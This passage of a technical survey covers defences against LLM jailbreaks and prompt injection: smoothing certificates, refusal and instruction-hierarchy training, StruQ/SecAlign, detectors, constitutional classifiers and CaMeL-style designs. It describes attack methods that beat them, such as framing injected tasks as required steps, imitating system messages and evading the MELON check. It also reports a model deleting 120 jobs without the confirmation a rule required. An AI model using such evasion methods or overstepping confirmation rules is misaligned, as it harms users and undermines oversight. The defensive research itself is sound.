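Several certificates from 2026 extend smoothing for chat models. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep the fixed parts of a prompt and randomly remove tokens from the rest. The certificate covers a limited number of changed tokens, and its calculation resembles the one for masking above. They also fine-tune the model to cope with missing text. On Llama 3, they report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while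 the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 74.3% for character-level smoothing. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks, so a stronger attack that changes more tokens than the certificate covers could succeed more often.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis that applies to smoothing defences in general. It also reports success against adaptive attacks on models that the defender can reach only through an API. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a certificate for multi-turn conversations.

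All certificates of this kind cover a defined set of edits, and paraphrases usually fall outside it. A synonym certificate covers synonym replacements for every word, but not added, deleted or reordered words. RanMASK allows any replacement word, but rewriting a sentence usually changes more than five words. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that RanMASK's accuracy on news texts fell to 19.8% under MAYA, an attack that can rephrase parts of a sentence as well as replace words.

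Erase-and-check has the same gap, because its proof requires the original harmful request to remain in the prompt word for word. If an attacker rewords the request or presents it as part of a story, the filter may still recognise it, but the certificate no longer guarantees this. Prompt injections fit the method even less well. An instruction such as "forward this message to the accounts department" may be harmless in an email from the user and harmful on a web page, and removing tokens cannot show who wrote it.

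## Training language models to refuse and to ignore injected instructions

A language model has no reliable way to tell who wrote an instruction. Before each reply, the system joins the developer's instructions (the system message), the user's request, and any emails, web pages or other tool output into one sequence of tokens. Marker tokens show where each part begins, but the model processes all the tokens with the same weights, and any of them can influence what it writes next. The model can therefore follow an instruction in a stranger's email as if it came from the user.

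Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into the name and address fields of web forms. They solved it by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence, so a developer can only influence how it treats each part, by explaining the parts in the prompt or by training the model.

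### Explaining the task in the prompt

Prompting takes the least work of these defences, because the developer only has to add text. Microsoft researchers proposed spotlighting in 2024. In one version, the developer separates the user's task from outside text with delimiters and adds instructions for how the model should treat each. Other versions insert a marker character between all the words of the outside text, or encode it, so that all of it looks different from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, because the model may not follow a request that appears only before a long document.

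Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) is a defence against jailbreaks. It uses gradients to find a safety prompt that makes the model refuse both known jailbreaks and new ones generated by automated attacks. This resembles adversarial training, except that RPO adjusts the prompt instead of the model's weights.

### Refusal training

For refusal training, developers collect harmful requests and pair each with a refusal. They add harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Fine-tuning then minimises

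loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired reply. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own replies, people or another model score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

Training examples can cover only some of the ways to make a forbidden request. A jailbreak may reword the request, put it in a story or spread it over several messages until it no longer resembles those the model learned to refuse. To test for this, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a set of jailbreaks, half of which came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also tested the model against attackers that adapted their approach over several turns, and counted a defence as successful only if the model withstood every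 attempt. OpenAI ran these tests without production safeguards such as classifiers.

OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors in both tests. This suggests the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, although the adaptive attackers also came from OpenAI's own testing programme.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, change the model's activations. If the activations that normally lead to a harmful answer no longer do so, the wording of the jailbreak should matter less. The training data consists of harmful requests with answers that comply, and a retain set of ordinary conversations and refusals. Training minimises

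loss = a · max(0, cos(h(harmful text), h₀(harmful text))) + b · ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖,

where h gives the activations of the model in training, h₀ gives those of the original model, and a and b set the balance between the two terms. The cosine (cos) shows how closely two lists of activations point in the same direction. At the start the two models are identical and the cosine is 1. Training pushes it towards 0, where the activations on harmful text are perpendicular to the original ones. The second term keeps the activations on other text close to what they were.

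If the training works, a model that starts writing a harmful answer will stop or produce nonsense. The method closely resembles representation-based unlearning, which pushes the activations towards a fixed random vector instead.

### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy that ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

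The training data includes conversations in which the instructions agree and others in which they conflict. To create conversations with agreeing instructions, the developers take a request such as "write a short recipe in French without nuts", split it into separate instructions and place these at different ranks. The desired reply follows all of them. When instructions conflict, the desired reply is what the model would have written without the lower-ranked instruction. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the whole inbox, the model should summarise the email without forwarding anything. The developers then train the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as in refusal training.

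Ranking instructions by source is a problem when users want the model to follow instructions in outside text. For example, a user may ask an agent to do the tasks on a shared list or install a program by following its manual. An agent that ignored every instruction in tool output could do neither. But if the agent follows instructions that seem relevant to the user's request, an attacker can write one that seems relevant.

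Models also sometimes break higher-ranked rules when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a session in which a system reminder required the user's explicit confirmation, in the current turn, before any deletion. The model treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs.

### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ (structured queries), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines training with a small program that prepares the input. The program puts the instruction and the data into separate sections labelled with reserved marker tokens. It also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot use them to mark a new section.

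The developers then fine-tune the model on inputs in this format. Some training examples have an extra instruction in the data section, sometimes after a fake reply that makes the original task look finished. The desired reply always answers only the genuine instruction, and the loss is the same as for refusal training. This loss makes the desired reply more likely but doesn't directly penalise the reply the attacker wants.

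SecAlign, from some of the same researchers, adds that penalty. Each training example contains an input with an injection, a good reply that answers the genuine instruction and a bad reply that obeys the injected one. Training minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] ),

where p is a reply's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, p equals p₀ for both replies, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the good reply twice as likely and the bad one 1,000 times less likely. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.38. This technique is called direct preference optimisation, and developers also use it to make assistants more helpful.

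Meta SecAlign, a later version, applies the method to the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The training used injections built from templates, in tasks where the model did not call tools.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on six of these defences: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO, circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. They also attacked four detectors and two methods that run a hidden check on the input. At least 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

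For each defence, they chose the kinds of attack that seemed most likely to work. They used the gradient attack, which needs the model's weights, only on RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker uses the model's numerical scores and makes 32 sets of five attempts on each case, learning from the results. The automated search needs only the system's visible behaviour to attack the prompting defences and Meta SecAlign. One language model proposes injections, another rates how close each came to succeeding, and the higher-rated injections guide the next proposals, for up to 800 queries.

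Nasr and colleagues collected the human attacks through a competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In all 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

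The next table shows how the two prompting defences against injection performed on AgentDojo, the public set of agent tasks. Each cell gives the success rate of AgentDojo's own fixed attack, followed by that of the automated search.

| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
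| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

The 1% for spotlighting is weak evidence that it is very effective, because that figure comes from Meta SecAlign, on which the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time anyway. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting made almost no difference even to the fixed attack. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 57% to 39%.

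Without any added defence, GPT-5 Mini completely resisted the fixed attack, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Spotlighting seems to have helped, since the rate fell to 47%. But results varied a lot between runs of the search, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini too. In the human competition, spotlighting had no consistent effect. In a single scenario, the share of successful submissions rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4.

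Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, fails against these attacks because the agent is still trying to fulfil that request.

The training defences also failed. The search attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time, whereas the model's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The median successful search took more queries on Meta SecAlign (37) than on the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B (14), but 37 is still very few. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case, mostly by imitating system-level messages in ordinary words, which deleting the reserved markers from the data does not prevent.

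The jailbreak defences did no better. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers and 98% against RPO. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. In one StruQ experiment, the attacker raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which shows only that language models tend to continue a repeated pattern.

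They compare the failures of the training defences to early adversarial training on images, where models learned to resist weak or precomputed attacks and then failed against new ones. Only training that searched for new attacks on the current model at every step gave image models meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. The classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained against HotFlip likewise remained vulnerable to typos that HotFlip had missed.

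The percentages cannot be used to rank the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original evaluation where they could, so the tasks, models and attacks differ. They also left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because most of the injections they tested could not change such a plan.

### A public competition against deployed models

Commercial developers can train on far more attacks than the academic projects did. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested 13 leading models in a three-week competition run by Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts.

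In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. For example, an agent might mark an important email about a contract deadline as read and then leave it out of its summary. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information. But participants had only one turn, so they could not respond to what the agent did. Gray Swan asked providers to switch off their extra filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning, so the results mainly reflect the models' own training.

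The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two Claude models scored 1.0% and 1.3%, and the GPT-5 models also did notably better than most. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 96% for Meta SecAlign, because Nasr and colleagues counted a case as broken if any of up to 800 queries succeeded. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%), after about 12,000 attempts on the Claude model. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

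Training seems to matter more than general ability for resisting attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both answered about 85% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was weak and could easily have arisen by chance.

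The competition also included Meta SecAlign. Dziemian and colleagues later collected up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, and 217 of these were against Meta SecAlign. Participants must therefore have broken it in at least 25 of the 33 scenarios open to text-only models. The competition did not include the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, so it cannot show how much the special training helped.

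Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a model only with attacks found on weaker models may therefore greatly overestimate its resistance.

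One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks presented the conversation as a simulation and the injected text as the simulation's controls. Because the models came from several companies, Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. They conclude that developers also need defences outside the model.

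### What the developers report

OpenAI's recent training resembles the kind that Nasr and colleagues recommend. The company trains its models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, which it rewards for finding attacks that work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 results for three models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect ones. The other two, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks.

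OpenAI reports that indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded 0.21% of the time, about an eighteenth of the rate for Sol. However, the tests came from GPT-Red, which was also used to train Astra. Gray Swan's benchmark is more independent and uses 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Astra, with safeguards enabled, and 27.0% of the time on Sol. This threefold improvement is not directly comparable with the eighteenfold one, because it measures success within 15 attempts rather than per attempt.

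Averages can also hide scenarios in which a model does very badly. In another test, OpenAI gave a browsing agent access to a simulated message board with posts that urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Both models nearly always found the board. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time, while Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not indicate how often it would happen in normal use.

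Google has published less data that outsiders can compare. In 2025, Google DeepMind described how it attacks successive versions of Gemini with adaptive injections and uses the results to make the model more resistant. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the highest success rate per attempt in Gray Swan's competition. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the collected attacks, they succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But VentureBeat notes that Google's safety report for Gemini 3 gives no absolute success rates. The most recent outside figure comes from Gray Swan's tracker, which shows a 2.3% attack success rate within 15 attacks for Gemini 4 Argon.

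Anthropic's results depend strongly on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, so the difference may be three scenarios out of 14.

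Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded in none of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of all such scenarios, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

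The attack success rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra come from different comparisons. Both included GPT-5.6 Sol, on which attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time in the comparison with Opus 5 and 27.0% in the one with Astra, so the second seems to have been harder. Attacks succeeded about a tenth as often on Opus 5 as on Sol, and about a third as often on Astra as on Sol. Both comparisons used collected attacks, and neither shows what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the newer model.

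In browser tests from November 2025, Anthropic measured the effect of the model separately from that of added safeguards. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and Anthropic reports the percentage of all attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
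| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 reduced the rate by about 40%, while the improved safeguards reduced it by at least 80% for every model.

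## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Besides training the model to respond differently, a provider can run a separate program that checks for attacks and blocks anything suspicious. The program may check the prompt, the answer or the model's activations. In an agent, it can also check each email or web page for injected instructions before the model processes it. Most of these programs are classifiers that score each text, and the provider chooses the threshold above which to block it.

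A filter works with an existing model and is easier to update than the model. However, an attacker can study the filter too, and it can block legitimate users by mistake.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. If its detector catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it flags 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are therefore malicious.

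Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The first row below repeats the example above, and the other two show what higher thresholds might give.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. A wrongly blocked user can often rephrase the request, so a provider might accept 10,000 automatic blocks. Human review is much harder at that threshold, because at two minutes per flag, reviewers would work for about 336 hours to find 95 attacks. Banning an account after a single flag would nearly always punish an innocent user.

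Flags are better evidence when a provider counts them by account. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a 0.4% chance of five or more if the errors are independent. Someone who tries 100 attacks would trigger about 95 flags. In practice, errors are not independent. For example, a chemist who asks about toxic compounds every day may trigger the detector repeatedly.

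### Perplexity filters and injection detectors

A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure how predictable a prompt is and rejects the least predictable ones. It targets automated attacks such as GCG, which often add nonsense strings. Suppose a prompt has 40 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 5%, and an attacker adds 20 nonsense tokens, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The perplexity rises from 20 to about 160. In a prompt with 1,000 ordinary tokens, the same string raises it only to about 23, so the filter should also measure short stretches of the prompt separately.

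The filter can wrongly reject harmless text that is hard to predict, such as unusual code. Attackers can also avoid it by writing fluent sentences, as in most of the successful injections that Nasr and colleagues published.

Injection detectors instead check text for the content of an attack. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small BERT-based classifiers, fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a commercial service whose design is not public. Nasr and colleagues tested all four on AgentDojo with the automated search described in the previous section. The results below are for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

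| Detector | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a detector. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep this advantage at a practical false positive rate. PromptGuard had little effect on ordinary tasks, unlike in the earlier Waterloo experiment, and little effect on the fixed attack.

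Many successful injections looked like routine office notes and did not openly tell the agent to ignore its user. A detector that flagged all such notes would also flag much real correspondence. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks.

The search received each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. But participants in the human competition, who did not have the scores, also got hundreds of injections past the detectors.

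### Detectors built on a secret

Some detectors give a model a hidden task and check whether the text under inspection disrupts it, as an injection should. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it from the task, so DataSentinel flags the text. The model is fine-tuned to be especially sensitive to injections.

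Nasr and colleagues defeated Data Sentinel with reinforcement learning. In one test, the user's task was to classify a text as positive or negative, and the attacker's was to check it for spam. The successful attacks redefined the user's task in ordinary language, so the detector still repeated its key and did not flag the input. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence.

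MELON runs an agent twice. The first run uses the real request and records the agent's tool calls. The second replaces the request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. Summarising should not require sending an email, for example, so if both runs call a tool to send the same email, an injection probably caused it.

The search beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without information about the defence. Some injections happened to work only in the first run. The rate rose to 95% when the search had information about the method, because it found injections that told the agent to behave normally if its task was to summarise. The attacker did not need to know the exact wording of the hidden request.

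MELON did better against human attackers. In a single scenario, the share of successful submissions fell in five of six model settings, for instance from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. But participants still found 69 successful injections.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a very small classifier that uses the activations the main model computes anyway. At each token, it calculates

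p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

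The labels used to train such a probe apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may begin with harmless text. If every token carried the same weight, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to positions with higher scores. With scores of −2, 0 and 3 at three positions, the last gets about 95% of the weight. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one token with an unusually high score does not trigger an alarm.

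On about 7,000 conversations from earlier human attacks, the best probe let through about 1.4%, nearly as few as a fine-tuned classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than either classifier alone because the classifiers tended to make different mistakes. The attackers had not designed these conversations to get past the probe.

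In June 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested attacks adapted to four detectors that use a model's internal signals. HiddenDetect compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusals. HSF trains a small classifier on the last layer, SaP checks whether the activations lie within a learned safe region, and GradSafe uses gradients. For each detector, the attack adjusted a string to minimise

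(1 − λ) · (loss for the forbidden answer) + λ · (loss for evading the detector),

where λ balances the two aims. The table gives the results on Llama 2 7B, including those for MTK, the researchers' own detector. MTK compares a prompt with harmless examples at every layer and flags unusual changes from one layer to the next.

| Detector | Ordinary GCG attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught | Harmless prompts with sensitive words flagged |
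|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 6% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 3% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 9% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 2% |

On Vicuna 7B, another old model, the first four detectors caught none of the adapted attacks, while MTK caught 85%. This result needs independent confirmation because MTK's designers also designed the attacks on it.

These attackers had the weights of both the model and the detector. That is realistic for a published model, but customers of a hosted service cannot compute gradients through a private probe.

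The last column covers harmless prompts such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge prompts, flagged 55% of them. Adding similar prompts to its training data reduced this to 26%. When the same was done for SaP, its detection of ordinary attacks fell from 73% to 41%.

### Constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests a much larger filtering system at Anthropic. The system is designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons.

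The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds new ones. The developers fine-tune the classifiers on this material and a large collection of harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new training data.

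One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, and after each token scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read answers as they are written, but the system cannot take back text it has already shown.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. No submission got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One initially seemed to, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the text.

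The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that focused on chemical weapons, needed less computation and used more examples of permitted content. They tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks, including types absent from the training data. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, and computation rose by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

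In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test made attacks easier in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

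### The cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which was not given the question, could not interpret it. The disguises also made the model less capable. On a graduate-level science test, two such attacks reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, though a better disguise might lower accuracy less.

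The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. This took more compute, so the researchers next added a smaller classifier that screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to the larger one. In the final version, a probe does the first check, and the final score combines its output with the larger classifier's.

The table compares each design's computation with that of the earlier system. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

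| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities / attack queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are much clearer than the gain in security. At the earlier system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The lower count for the final system could therefore be luck, and the questions and rewards also changed between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers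 in sequence, but this took considerable effort and automated tools.

During a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system's probe sent 5.5% of requests to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the 10 million requests in the earlier example would lead to 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. Even if the system caught all 100 malicious requests, they would account for only 2% of its refusals. Automatic screening can work at that rate, but a person could not usefully treat each refusal as evidence of an attack.

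### Later tests and the value of a narrow target

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. AISI believes it is the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's system. The announcement refers to the system from the 3,700-hour public test, so it does not show whether the attack also works on the successor, which uses less compute. AISI recommends monitoring patterns across many requests, because defences that check one interaction at a time have difficulty stopping this attack.

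Filters can still make attacks take much longer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from late 2025, Davies described AISI's tests of two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to jailbreak and the second more than seven hours. He attributed such gains more to deliberate work on classifiers and training than to smarter models. AISI had nevertheless broken every model it tested.

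Differences between companies are also large. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports July tests that combined more than 60 publicly known techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 had been spent. The tests covered each company's safeguards as a whole, and attackers with new techniques might succeed where the search failed.

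Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Detectors seem able to do more than this when the provider can define narrowly what is forbidden. Davies reported that jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

A complicated weapons project requires many correct answers. In the test of Anthropic's prototype, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If someone needed ten answers and had an independent 60% chance of getting each, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. By contrast, a prompt injection may need to work only once to leak a file. Its instructions can also concern any subject, so a provider cannot stop injections with a list of forbidden topics.

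Requests about cybersecurity are harder to sort into permitted and forbidden than requests about chemical weapons, because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that in mid-2026 Amazon got past Claude Fable 5's restrictions by presenting a security exercise as a request to repair code. Anthropic brought the model back after three weeks with stricter safeguards, which also blocked some clearly harmless uses.

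## Limiting what a manipulated system can do

Training and detectors both try to stop a model from obeying injected text, but adaptive attackers have beaten most of the defences of this kind that researchers have tested seriously. A developer can instead assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and make sure that a fooled model can do little harm. Ordinary program code then determines which actions are possible, and it applies the same rules however an attacker words the injected text.

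### Fewer permissions and a human check

Since the 1970s, security engineers have followed the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises an inbox needs to read mail but not to send or delete it. If an email contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the assistant has no tool for doing so, though the attacker can still make the summary wrong.

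Many tasks need permissions that an attacker could misuse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once an agent may send email, an injected instruction can make it send sensitive data in a plausible message. A developer can narrow the permission, for instance by allowing email only to addresses inside the company, but then the agent can't write to customers.

The system can also ask the user before each consequential action. Ordinary code should write the question and show the actual recipient and attachment, because a manipulated model might describe the action falsely. If the questions are frequent, the user will probably soon stop reading the details. Someone who is asked about 40 actions a day and meets one injection a month sees about 1,200 harmless requests for every malicious one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adds that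 attackers can also deceive the person who gives the approval.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) propose the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can provide reliable guarantees, so their designs restrict what an agent can do.

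In 2023, Willison described an influential design of this kind, the dual-model pattern. A privileged model plans the work and controls the tools, but receives only the user's request. A quarantined model processes the emails and web pages, but has no tools. An ordinary program passes information between them. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model directs the program to fetch the email, send it to the quarantined model to be summarised, and display the result. The program stores the email and the summary under names such as EMAIL and SUMMARY. The privileged model receives only those names, so instructions injected into the email never reach it.

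However, an attacker can still make the quarantined model return false information. The privileged model may then choose the right action but carry it out with data the attacker supplied.

### CaMeL and the tampered meeting note

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds checks on the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send the budget file to the address in Tuesday's meeting note. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language:

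```
note = read_note("Tuesday meeting")
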